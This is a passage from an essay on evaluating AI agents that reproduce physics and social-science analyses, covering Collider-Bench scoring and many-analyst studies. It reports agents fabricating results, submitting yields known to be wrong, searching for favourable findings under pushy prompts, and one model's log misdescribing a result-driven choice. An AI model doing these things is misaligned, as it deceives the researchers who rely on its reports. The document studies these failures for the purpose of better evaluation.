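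Faroughy and colleagues suggest that a tool for checking cross sections and normalisation could raise scores without changing how agents select events. Another benchmark provides some evidence for this. In *HEPTABench*, Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a long calculation about particles that travel some distance before decaying. All four were more accurate and more consistent when they had specialised physics tools as well as ordinary programming tools.

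A more direct test would give agents the correct cross section and branching fraction and leave the rest of the full tasks unchanged. If Opus 4.7's total on high-H<sub>T</sub> T5Wg became correct, one of those two factors was the cause. If it stayed three times too high, the agent must be accepting too many events or making a mistake in the final calculation.

### Checking where the numbers came from

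The instructions forbid agents from copying yields from the paper's figures or from HEPData, the public database where LHC experiments post their results, but agents can open both.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, therefore inspected the output, scripts and a log extract from each of 364 runs. Six agents making three runs on each of the full and shape-only tasks would produce about that many. The judge passed 87% of the runs, failed 6% and classed another 6% as fabricated.

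Failed runs had usually timed out, produced a malformed file, left the simulation unfinished or made an identifiable mistake in the analysis. In fabricated runs, the submitted numbers did not come from a working simulation. Some scripts contained a ready-made list of yields to use if the simulation failed. Others drew random numbers from an invented distribution, and some used the published yields after their own selection left no events. Most of the fabricated runs came from Haiku 4.5, and a few came from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

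A run can pass even when its physics is wrong. In one passing run, Opus 4.7 noticed that the simulated detector was treating an invisible particle as visible and corrected the error. The corrected simulation did not finish in time, so the agent submitted yields that it had actually computed with the faulty one but knew to be wrong.

The judge can also raise a score. If an agent calculated yields but never wrote them into the file, the judge can recover them from the log for the benchmark to score. This fairly avoids penalising a clerical slip, but it makes the judge's accuracy matter more. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones, as Salunkhe and colleagues did for RECLAIM, would show how reliable it is.

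Faroughy and colleagues left fabricated runs out of the averages but counted failed ones, giving an empty file a distance of 1. This can favour a dishonest agent. Suppose two agents each get distances of 0.3 and 0.4 in two runs, and their simulations crash in the third. One submits an empty file and averages 0.57. The other makes up its yields, so that run is left out and it averages 0.35, although its work was no better.

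Excluding fabricated runs has little effect on the published ranking because Haiku 4.5 did so badly in its remaining runs, but its averages come from few runs. On two tasks the judge classed all its runs as fabricated, so it has no full-yield score, and on two more its score comes from a single run. That implies at least ten exclusions out of 30, though the table of shape distances suggests slightly fewer. Also giving fabricated runs a distance of 1 would remove the advantage of excluding them, and reporting their number separately would keep the information about honesty.

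### Newer agents and a different kind of reference

All these scores date from May 2026, and both leading agents have since had successors. The abstract of *ColliderBench*, a September talk in Vienna by one of the designers, gives no newer scores (Palacios Schweitzer, 2026). In July, *Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations* (2026) said that non-experts could not yet automate recasting, and a physicist supervised every step of the work it reports.

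*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) gave more recent models a related test. Agents wrote a complete analysis using one simulated dataset, and the designers then ran the finished program on other simulated datasets in which they had secretly changed the answer. For example, the Higgs boson might have a mass of 115 GeV instead of the real 125. An agent gains nothing by remembering or looking up the published value, and the reference result has no error because the designers chose it. The datasets also come from CMS's full detector simulation, so the agents don't have to approximate it with Delphes.

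Gemini 4 Argon scored 60% of what an expert's analysis scored on the same data, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. These percentages can't be converted into *Collider-Bench* distances, because the agents measured quantities such as the Higgs mass and their scores also depended on whether their stated uncertainties were realistic. But the newer models are still inconsistent. On the Higgs mass task, Opus 5.5 reached 89% in its best session and averaged 49%.

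Novák and colleagues also varied how much help the agents got, from a bare statement of the task to a plan written by an expert. The five leading models did no better with the expert plan than with the version that gave only some physics background. Missing instructions therefore don't seem to be what limits the best agents, at least on these tasks.

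## What counts as a pass in the collider benchmark

*Collider-Bench* mainly reports distances, but Faroughy and colleagues also count passes. A prediction passes if its distance from the reference yields is below 0.33, the worst result that a physicist supervising Claude Opus 4.7 got on any of the ten tasks. A prediction with a perfect shape can pass even if its total is up to 33% too high or too low.

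Faroughy and colleagues call this threshold deliberately lenient, because an agent only has to match the weakest supervised reproduction. The supervised runs also showed that the public software can get within 0.33 of the reference on every task.

This helps explain large gaps. On the low-H<sub>T</sub> T5Wg task, GPT-5.5's average distance was 0.79, while the physicist's was at most 0.33. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the agent's yields must have differed from the physicist's by at least 0.79 − 0.33 = 0.46 on average, on the same scale. Both had the same public software, so its shortcomings compared with CMS's own software can't explain that part of the gap.

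Results near the threshold are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's average distance is below the 0.33 threshold on three tasks, and Opus 4.7's is below it on two. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would reduce both counts to one, while raising it to 0.47 would increase them to six for GPT-5.5 and three for Opus 4.7.

### One threshold for ten tasks

The noise floor should vary from task to task, but the benchmark applies the highest of ten values, 0.33, to every task. If the physicist got 0.05 on an easy task, an agent with a distance of 0.30 would pass despite being six times as far off. But if 0.33 is typical of good work on the task that set the threshold, about half of all equally good attempts at that task would fail.

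Faroughy and colleagues rated the tasks' difficulty from the supervised runs, but the ratings don't always match the agents' results. They rated low-H<sub>T</sub> T6gg as easy, yet Opus 4.7 averaged 11.3 on it without supervision. They put the compressed T2tt task in the hardest group, but GPT-5.5 came close to passing it with an average of 0.37. The paper plots the supervised predictions, but its tables of distances cover only the six agents. Adding the ten supervised distances would allow a separate threshold for each task.

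The designers plan to add many more tasks. If they keep basing the threshold on the maximum across all tasks, it can only stay the same or rise as tasks are added, and any rise would make the old tasks easier to pass even though they hadn't changed.

Each task also has only one supervised prediction, which shows what is attainable but not how much experts differ. If the only physicist to attempt a task got 0.10, an agent's 0.18 would look nearly twice as bad as expert work, but it would look respectable if a second physicist working from the same paper had got 0.20.

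### The physicist could see the reference

In the supervised runs described in the paper's appendix, Opus 4.7 wrote most of the code, while the physicist chose the next step, checked whether results were physically plausible, and decided on particle definitions, cross sections and event weights. The workflow ended by comparing the yields with the reference values, which the agents working alone were not allowed to do. The physicist also judged whether a discrepancy came from the detector model or from a mistake in the code.

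Faroughy and colleagues don't report how often the comparison led to a correction. If it did so regularly, 0.33 is the distance left after someone had used the answer to debug the analysis. A physicist without the answer would probably do worse, which would make the threshold less lenient than it looks. Seeing the reference can also hide mistakes, because people tend to stop looking for errors once the numbers agree, even if they agree only because two errors cancel.

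One remedy is to finish the analysis before looking at the answer, but making the answer inaccessible is safer. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a case study of an agent working on a collider analysis, cautions that its test was not formally blinded, because no technical barrier limited what the agent could look up.

The floor also depends on where the reference values come from. Faroughy and colleagues usually describe them as published yields, but in one passage they write that the values come from "curated reference recasts or public validation records", depending on the task. If a reference is itself a recast made with public software, much of the toolchain difference cancels out, so the floor for that task should be lower.

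### What contributes to the floor

Even a flawless analysis would not have a distance of zero. One reason is that it relies on a limited number of simulated events. A count of 400 selected events has a random error of about 5%, but the effect on the distance is larger because the events are spread over several bins. If *N* selected events fall into the bins in shares *p<sub>k</sub>*, the typical distance from counting error alone is

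$$d_{\text{count}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\sum_k p_k^2}}$$

For 400 events in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, this gives 0.08. With 40,000 events it falls to 0.008, but if the selection is strict, getting that many events can require a very large simulation. *Ravel-HEP*, a small open-source project for agent-assisted recasting, simulated 60,000 events for one pair of particle masses and still had counting errors of 4.0% and 4.5% in the main signal regions.

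The reference can also be slightly wrong, because the benchmark's rules allow designers to read reference values off published plots. On a logarithmic axis that covers four powers of ten in 400 pixels, a two-pixel error changes a value by almost 5%. If every bin has an independent error of about that size, the distance is 0.05.

A 15% difference in the cross section gives an otherwise perfect prediction a distance of 0.15. Theoretical uncertainties can be that large. *Reinterpreting the ATLAS HHH→6b Search with CheckMATE and Rivet* (Procter, Rolbiecki and Siódmok, 2026) uses a cross section for the production of three Higgs bosons with an uncertainty of roughly 15% in each direction. The floor should include the resulting distance only if the original paper doesn't specify its cross section. If it does, using another value is an agent error.

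Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The three examples give √(0.08² + 0.05² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.18. For the total to reach 0.33, the detector model and gaps in the selection rules would together have to contribute 0.28.

A single setting can have a large effect on the result. *Ravel-HEP* lowered the minimum momentum required of the leading quark or gluon when generating events from 50 to 20 GeV, and the yield in one signal region rose by 41%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 68%. Two people who chose different values for this setting could get yields that differ by more than the threshold.

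An agent's run-to-run variation affects how much a single pass means, though it does not belong in the floor. Across the ten tasks, the median standard deviation of the distance is about 0.1 for GPT-5.5 and 0.36 for Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.7's distance typically varies between runs by more than the threshold.

### Working without the detector simulator

Faroughy and colleagues removed Delphes, the program that approximates the detector, from the toolchain to test how much it mattered. GPT-5.5 then repeated the full-yield tasks with the same papers, instructions and other tools. It found that Delphes was missing and, without being told to, wrote simplified detector models in Python.

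It scored about as well as before on several tasks, but clearly worse on the four tasks from the photon search that separates high and low H<sub>T</sub>. Faroughy and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend more on detector details, such as how well the detector measures missing momentum and how often an event ends up in the wrong bin. A small error in jet energy could also move an event across the boundary between high and low H<sub>T</sub>.

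The toolchain difference could still be large on the other tasks, even though their scores are similar. If the published total is 100, predictions of 80 and 120 with the right shape both have a distance of 0.20, although the second is 50% larger than the first. Comparing the two sets of yields directly would show whether this happened.

The test also mixes the effect of the detector model with the agent's other choices, because GPT-5.5 wrote a new analysis. On the four photon tasks, GPT-5.5's distance had standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.47 when Delphes was available, so even a clear deterioration is hard to measure precisely. A cleaner test would generate one set of collisions, pass it through both detector models and apply the same selection code to each.

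Even that test would not measure how much Delphes differs from CMS's full simulation, a difference that affects everyone outside CMS. A detector model that works well for one search can be too crude for another, which is another reason to set the threshold separately for each task.

### How physicists check a recast

Physicists validating a recast by hand check the final yield and also compare the number of events left after each selection step with the experiment's cut-flow table. The following numbers are invented.

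| Selection step | Events left, published | Events left, recast | Share passing this step, published | Share passing this step, recast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic photon | 60% | 57% | 60% | 57% |
| Photon not along missing momentum | 54% | 51% | 90% | 89% |
| Large missing momentum | 40% | 25% | 74% | 49% |
| High H<sub>T</sub> | 30% | 19% | 75% | 76% |

The recast's final yield is 37% too low, and nearly all of the shortfall arises at the third step. The H<sub>T</sub> rule is probably fine, since the recast keeps the right share of the events that reach it. A physicist would therefore check the missing momentum first. One possible cause is the mistake seen in the Opus 4.7 run, where the simulated detector treated an invisible particle as visible.

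*Ravel-HEP* gives a real example from a search for events with three leptons. In one calculation, its code had measured the invisible momentum and the leptons in different frames of reference. Correcting this raised the number of events selected in one region from 43 to 95 out of the same 200,000. The published result corresponds to about 124 events, so the shortfall fell from 65% to 23%. The remaining gap of 29 events is nearly three times the counting error on 95, so something else is probably still wrong, such as the detector model or another selection rule.

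Abdallah and colleagues found that some cut-flow tables list the steps in a different order from the paper's text, and that experiments scale the counts in several incompatible ways. They recommend giving the cumulative percentage of events that pass, with enough digits for a precise comparison. Some experiments also publish fragments of analysis code, but recasters have found significant errors in several of these fragments because the experiments had not used them for the published analysis.

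There is no standard percentage for a good recast, although the measure of agreement that Abdallah and colleagues requested would give a minimum for each search. The public collections of recast analyses document their checks case by case, as MadAnalysis 5 does in its validation notes. CheckMATE, another collection, had 57 validated analyses in 2020 and 23 that its developers could validate only partly, because the experiments had not released enough information. For those 23, even an expert would find it hard to tell a good recast from a mediocre one.

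More detailed releases help a lot. Procter and colleagues rebuilt a search by ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC, for events with three Higgs bosons. The search selects events with neural networks, and ATLAS had published the networks and the distribution of every input. Procter and colleagues needed these distributions to work out what some of the inputs meant.

The ATLAS paper uses "root-mean-square" for what most people call the standard deviation, a habit inherited from a physics software package. If a set of jet-pair masses has an average of 200 GeV and a standard deviation of 80 GeV, its root-mean-square is √(200² + 80²) ≈ 215 GeV. An agent that took the term literally would feed the network 215 instead of 80. The program would run without an error, but comparing the output with the published distribution would make the mistake obvious.

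Procter and colleagues built the search in two frameworks, CheckMATE and Rivet, which approximate the detector differently. Both agreed very well with most of the ATLAS distributions. This is good evidence that the remaining differences between the frameworks don't matter much for this search.

### What agents have rebuilt since

Some later studies avoid the detector problem. Costa, Doglioni and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRivet*, had language models write Rivet code for published measurements that the experiments had already corrected for detector effects. They tested three models, with three runs each, on one ATLAS and one CMS paper. People fixed compilation errors but left physics mistakes alone.

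ATLAS released its official code for one of the measurements while the study was under review, which gave Costa and colleagues an independent reference. They ran the official code and the agents' code on the same simulated events, so different event generators or detector models could not cause a mismatch. The results for the photon's transverse momentum agreed within 5%. Costa and colleagues attribute the small differences to choices in how the code defines particles and selects events. Such choices may therefore add only a few percent to the floor for a standard quantity in a fairly clear paper.

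A more complicated quantity had much larger errors. One GPT-5.5 run gave a result twice as high as the other two GPT-5.5 runs because it counted both solutions of an equation instead of picking one at random, as the paper specified. The other two agreed reasonably well with two Claude Opus 4.6 runs, but all four were a factor of four below the official result because the code had not divided by the correct bin size. Someone with only the agents' results might have taken this agreement between models from different companies as confirmation.

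Costa and colleagues traced most of the physics mistakes to ambiguous definitions in the papers. For instance, the CMS paper doesn't specify whether to scale a distribution by all selected events or only those within the plot's range. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 chose differently, and neither choice is clearly wrong.

Agents have also reproduced measurements from real collisions. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* (2026), a supervised Codex agent measured how often proton collisions produce a particle called the J/ψ. Across 39 bins, the ratio of its result to the published one averaged 1.000 with a root-mean-square scatter of 0.215, which shows that individual bins can have sizeable errors even when the average is almost perfect. If the scatter is similar in large and small bins, it corresponds to a *Collider-Bench* distance of about 0.2. This distance is only a rough guide because real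 data have their own counting errors.

In *Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations*, agents working with a physicist simulated an ATLAS measurement of top quarks produced together with a Z boson. The simulation agreed with the data in every bin but one, where it was about three standard deviations above the data. The agents had perfectly reproduced the simulation in the ATLAS paper, so the discrepancy comes from an unusual value in the data rather than a mistake by the agents. Changing the simulation to match that value would have made the reproduction worse.

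The same study examined simulations that run normally but calculate the wrong thing. In one test, two ways of entering the same W boson process in MadGraph give cross sections of 6.79 and 7.67 picobarns. The results differ by 13% because, by default, MadGraph does not apply the lepton selection to particles from a separately specified decay. An agent that made this mistake in *Collider-Bench* would see no error message and could still pass the threshold of 0.33.

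The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B never explained this difference correctly in ten attempts on its own, but it succeeded in five with a set of specialised MadGraph agents. Across five such questions, its correct answers rose from 11 out of 50 to 27 when those agents could also use notes from earlier work. A stronger model would probably do better, but the results show why a physicist still needs to check a simulation that finishes without errors.

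### Reading a gap above the floor

The checks below start with those that need only the submitted numbers and end with those that take a specialist's time. They work best with a task-specific floor, such as the physicist's distance on that task, instead of 0.33.

1. Compare the totals. If the total is wrong and the shape is right, check the cross section, branching fraction, luminosity and number of generated events. A ratio close to a whole number is a useful clue, as with the factors of two and four in *AgentRivet*.

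2. Rescale the prediction to the published total and compare the shapes, allowing for the counting error in each bin. If only the last bin is too low, the agent may have cut it off too early. In one *Collider-Bench* task, the last bin runs from 1,300 to 1,600 GeV in the file, but the instructions say to include everything above 1,300.

3. Compare the counts after each selection step. If the experiment didn't publish a cut-flow table, the supervised reproduction can supply one, since Opus 4.7 wrote code for such tables during those runs. The agent's selection code can also be run on the physicist's simulated events. If it gives the physicist's yields, the agent's mistake is in the simulation, and if it doesn't, at least part of the problem is in the selection.

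4. Change the toolchain. Pass the same generated collisions through a second detector model, for example Rivet's instead of Delphes, and keep the selection rules fixed. If the yield moves by 20%, a gap of 20% is weak evidence against the agent. If it hardly moves, the detector is a less likely cause, although both models could share a weakness that CMS's full simulation doesn't have.

5. Ask a second expert to do the task from the same paper and software, without seeing the reference or the first expert's work. If the second expert's result is close to the agent's, the paper probably leaves an important choice open. If both experts agree with each other and the agent doesn't, the agent has made a mistake or missed a convention that the experts know, and reruns with that convention in the instructions would show which.

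## Questions on which competent analysts disagree

A second expert is a useful check on an agent if experts usually agree, but on some questions they don't. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams the same nine yes-or-no questions and the same brain scans, taken from 108 people as they made decisions about risk. Each question was whether activity in one part of the brain changed significantly with some feature of the task, such as the size of a possible loss.

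To answer, each team had to correct for head movements, smooth the images, build a statistical model and decide how strong a signal had to be to count. The teams could start from the raw scans or from a partly processed version, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes. No two teams prepared the scans the same way, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*.

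On one question, 84% of the teams found a significant effect. On three others 6% did, and on the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. Some teams gave different answers even though their maps of brain activity from an earlier stage of the analysis were very similar.

One team's answers would make a poor reference result. Two teams picked at random agree on about 70% of the answers, so an agent as good as a typical team would score about 70% against another team's answers, while an agent that answered "no" every time without opening the data would score 72%.

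*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports on 73 teams that tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, the question from Brady and Finnigan's 2014 study. Differences in the teams' methods explained very little of the spread in their results. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that identified factors explained 2.6% of the spread and that 95.2% was unexplained.

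Part of that spread may come from the vagueness of the question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the data contain two measures of immigration and six of policy support, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. An estimate about pensions and one about housing can differ and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate the common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. An agent given a vague question is in the same situation.

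### An agent reanalyses 180 published claims

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave an agent one claim from each of 180 studies, mostly in psychology, economics and political science. Trained annotators had written each claim as a plain statement with a direction, for example that one condition raises an outcome more than another. By design, the claims did not specify the statistical model.

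The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, received the claim, the paper and a dataset, but not the original code. It had to choose one reasonable analysis and was not allowed to copy the published statistic. It worked on each study five times from scratch. Holtdirk and colleagues then averaged the five effect sizes and took a majority vote on whether the data supported the claim.

They compared results using Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. For other kinds of analysis, they converted the test statistic. A *t* statistic with ν degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of people in a simple study, becomes

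$$d = \frac{2t}{\sqrt{\nu}}$$

An agent's average counted as a match under the strict tolerance if it was within 0.05 of the published *d*, and under the broad tolerance if it was within 0.20. The strictness of both tolerances depends heavily on the size of the study. The table shows which *t* statistics would pass if the published *t* were 2.5.

| Degrees of freedom | Published *d* | Passes within 0.05 | Passes within 0.20 |
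|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.25 to 2.75 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 1.25 to 3.75 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0 to 5 | −7.5 to 12.5 |

To pass the strict test on a study of about 100 people, the agent has to do nearly the same analysis as the original, but on a survey of 10,000 it can pass even if it finds no effect at all.

The agent produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. The effect size was within 0.05 of the published value in 24% of them and within 0.20 in 50%, and the agent's conclusion matched the original in 80%. Some of these tasks were not reproductions, because the agent got data from a later replication with new participants when the original data were unavailable. Success rates were higher with the original data.

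Averaging five runs also hides some of the variation between them. If the published *d* is 0.30 and the runs give 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.50, the average matches exactly, although four of the five runs missed the strict tolerance by a wide margin.

### Agents and human reanalysts

Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the agent with people on 82 of the studies. These studies came from a project in which 507 analysts had reanalysed 100 papers over several years. The original data were available for most of the 82.

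| Agreement with the original paper | Agent | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

The 12-point lead at the strict tolerance amounts to about ten studies and could be due to chance. The tasks also differed, because the human analysts could choose whatever analysis they thought best, whereas the agent was instructed to follow the paper's methods section. A score based on distance from the original paper therefore penalises the human analysts for choices they were allowed to make.

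The conclusions are even harder to compare. Every claim in the sample was a finding from the original paper, so an agent that always answered "same conclusion" would score 100%. The agent's 95% may reflect good analysis, but a tendency to agree with published papers would produce it too. Evaluators could distinguish the two by adding claims that the data clearly contradict and measuring how often the agent accepts them.

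Giving the agent the methods section made almost no difference to how often it matched the paper. It came within 0.05 of the published result in 24% of studies with the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the claim and the structure of the dataset already lead the agent to one plausible analysis. That seems likely if researchers release files that contain only the variables and people they used, because such a file reveals many of their choices. If this explanation is right, the remaining mismatches would come mostly from details the methods section doesn't specify or instructions the agent doesn't follow.

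Other models did slightly better. GPT-5.5 was within 0.05 in 34% of studies and GLM-5.1 in 31%. Telling Opus 4.7 to be supportive or sceptical of the claim had little effect. Its conclusion matched the original in 82% of studies with supportive instructions and 77% with sceptical ones.

### Changing the model or the persona

Other instructions have much larger effects. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI help makes programming tasks take longer, and whether watching more television news goes with a closer link between people's ideology and their policy views. They specified the exact quantity to estimate, which avoids the problem Engzell raised. The agents still reached different answers, and their estimates on the television question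 ranged from negative to positive.

Bertran and colleagues used four models and five *personas*, descriptions in the prompt of how the agent should approach its work. One persona was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. The fourth instructed the agent to look for supporting results within normal practice, and the fifth encouraged it to try many analyses until something worked.

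The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question between the most sceptical persona and the one that searched hardest for support. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The choice of model also had a large effect on the football and programming questions, but a smaller one on the television question.

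An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked every run for serious faults and passed 67%. It rejected more than half the runs with the two personas that looked for support, compared with 21% to 23% for the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models tested, and it rejected only 18% of its own runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three models. This may be because it was the best analyst, but a judge from another company would have provided better evidence.

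Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief alone could steer an agent's analysis. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing views on four questions, including the immigration question, and asked them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

The average effects estimated by agents assigned opposing views on immigration differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The agents' results were nearly identical at first and diverged over the ten rounds. For instance, two agents found a similar negative effect in a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent treated it as possibly distorted by differences between countries and added more controls.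 Each agent then tended to report a result that suited its assigned view.

These results go out of date quickly. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. Their results with Sonnet 4.6 were similar to those Miao and colleagues had reported, with 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents finding a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents finding a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction its persona favored.

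However, prompts that press for a result still affect the newer models. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for "one compelling, defensible finding" in simulated data with no real effects, it reported a significant result for 97 of 99 datasets. A benchmark that tests only for political bias would not detect this.

### Alternative analyses of the cancer findings

Cancer statistics seem less sensitive to the analyst's choices. Liu and colleagues had agents check the 579 findings their agent had fully reproduced in SEER-Repro for reasonable alternative choices that would change the papers' conclusions. Six combinations of model and method flagged 55 findings, or 9.5%, as possibly affected in a major way.

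A co-author with medical expertise examined ten flagged cases and found that in nine, no defensible alternative made a consequential change. In one of the nine, an agent had used a different definition of bone cancer. This added 3,974 records and made survival appear to improve significantly, but it also changed which disease the study was about. In another, the agent only restated a caution already in the paper. The tenth case, a comparison of melanoma trends inside and outside the nasal cavity, needs a statistician.

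Ten cases are too few to show how many of the 55 flags are right. If a quarter of them were right, ten chosen at random would all be harmless about 6% of the time. The search may also have missed some findings, since 41 of the 55 were each flagged by only one of the six combinations. With so little overlap, another combination would probably flag something new.

The design also makes the cancer findings look more stable than the immigration results. Liu and colleagues mostly changed one analysis choice at a time, while Miao's agents could change the outcome, the countries and the model together. Liu and colleagues also excluded findings that the agent couldn't fully reproduce, including some that failed because the paper underspecified the analysis. Those are probably the most sensitive findings. Still, none of the 39 reports that their agents wrote from a research question alone contradicted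 a paper's central conclusion. This is better evidence of stability, because those agents chose the whole analysis themselves.

### How often a different answer is defensible

Scoring agents against a single published answer would be unfair if most mismatches were defensible alternatives. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that most are not. Agents received research questions from 30 papers about language models, such as how accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text, and had to design and run their own experiments. An LLM judge split their conclusions into single claims and checked each against the original paper.

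Wang and colleagues then classified the *false positives*, the claims that the original findings did not support. Depending on the agent, 4.5% to 10.9% of them were plausible alternatives, while between 76% and 95% either contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question. For the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, about half of all claims were false positives, so alternatives made up about 5% of its claims. The runs date from August 2025, and newer agents probably make fewer plain mistakes, which would make alternatives a larger share of their false positives.

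Some claims classed as contradictory may be defensible, because any claim that conflicts with the paper goes into that category, even if the agent's analysis is as good as the original. On the immigration question, a competent analysis that found a positive effect would count as contradictory if the reference paper had found a negative one. The 4.5% to 10.9% range is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often competent analysts would agree with the agent.

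### Scoring by position in the spread

One way to score an agent when there is no single right answer is to see how unusual its result is. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value* for this. They collect many analyses of the same data, keep those that pass a review, and ask how many are at least as extreme as the reported result. If *t*<sub>0</sub> is that result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the collection, then

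$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

A result near the middle of a collection of analyses has an m-value close to 1, and one in the most extreme 5% has an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues built the collection for the immigration question from 4,392 analyses by agents with different views, for about $100. Of the results human researchers had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had reported typical analyses.

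The m-value depends on who supplied the collection. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make a strongly negative result look more ordinary without any change in the data. A small m-value doesn't show that an analysis is wrong, because if most analysts ignore a flaw in the data and one corrects for it, the correct result may be the outlier.

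Comparing an agent's result with the range of analysts' results is unreliable when there are few analysts. If five analysts and an agent are equally good and work independently, each of the six is equally likely to have the highest result, and equally likely to have the lowest. The agent therefore falls outside the analysts' range one time in three. The project with 507 analysts and 100 papers had about five analysts per paper. With 70 analysts, the same agent would fall outside the range about 3% of the time.

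### Scoring by a list of valid analyses

Specialists can list the acceptable choices in advance instead of comparing results. An agent then passes if it makes only choices on the list and carries them out correctly. This lets an unusual but valid analysis pass without accepting a mistake just because many analysts make it.

A complete list of valid choices is difficult to write. In an analysis by Bertran and colleagues, cited by Balaji and colleagues, about a third of the agents' 1,120 decisions didn't fit a fixed list of categories. Agents can help to fill in such a list but may also leave gaps. In Miao and colleagues' study, only about 80% of the human analyses used methods that also appeared in the agents' work. A benchmark would need a way to add valid choices missing from its list and rescore the agents that had already used them.

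Even an incomplete list makes attribution easier, because it separates the choice of an analysis from its execution. A specialist can write independent code for the analysis the agent says it did and compare the two numbers. Both analyses use the same data and choices, so the tolerance can be very tight. If the numbers differ, the agent's code or its description is wrong. If they match, the only remaining question is whether the choices were reasonable.

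Bertran and colleagues similarly gave agents one human team's documented method for the football question and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the details that method left unstated didn't matter much.

### Scoring by a review of the reasoning

Reviewers can judge whether the agent's choices make sense, but they disagree too. Miao and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields to look for major errors in 40 of the agents' analyses, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three passed 31 of the analyses. Agreement between pairs of reviewers was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM judge agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing everything.

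Those reviewers saw a summary of each analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper would give. A summary of one sensible analysis can't show that the agent tried 99 others and picked the one it liked, so a reviewer needs the full log to check for this.

Even an agent's log can give a misleading account of how it chose a result. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding about immigration for a think tank. The model tried six measures of welfare support and chose the one with the clearest effect, but in the log it called this search a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

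To test this, they reran the agent on random subsets of the countries. The agent chose the same analysis again in 79 of 500 runs where it gave a result at least as significant as the original, but in only 32 of 500 where the result was weaker. The choice therefore depended on the result, regardless of what was in the log. Correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding remained significant. Its m-value of 0.23 was unremarkable, because a result's position in a spread is weak evidence of how an agent arrived at it.

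### How a wide spread hides errors

When results vary widely, a wrong analysis can easily look normal. For the immigration question, the middle 95% of the analyses Miao and colleagues collected have z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9. Suppose the right z-score for an agent's chosen analysis is −2.5, but the agent reads the answer scale backwards and reports 2.5. This error reverses the conclusion, but the reported score is still inside the range.

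This can also happen with the data. Gunsilius and colleagues found that the file Miao and colleagues had released assigned some respondents to the wrong country and some survey questions to the wrong columns. They suspect the errors arose when the file was prepared for release and did not affect the original study. When they ran the experiment on both versions, the difference in average z-score between anti- and pro-immigration agents was −3.8 with the faulty file and −4.5 with the corrected one. The published figure was −4.2, so nobody could have spotted the faulty file from that result.

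The reanalysis of 180 claims had a similar problem. In nine runs, an agent reported a rank statistic of 15 as a z-score, which the conversion turned into an effect size of about 40,000. Holtdirk and colleagues caught this because they checked every effect size above 10. The same kind of mistake could easily produce a *d* of 0.8, which would pass as an ordinary difference between analysts.

Errors left in a collection of analyses also widen the spread of results, which makes further errors harder to detect. Studies of analytical variation usually assume that every analysis they collect is valid. That is reasonable for describing how much analysts differ, but a benchmark that uses the same collection as its reference accepts every mistaken result in it.

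### Agreement from shared habits

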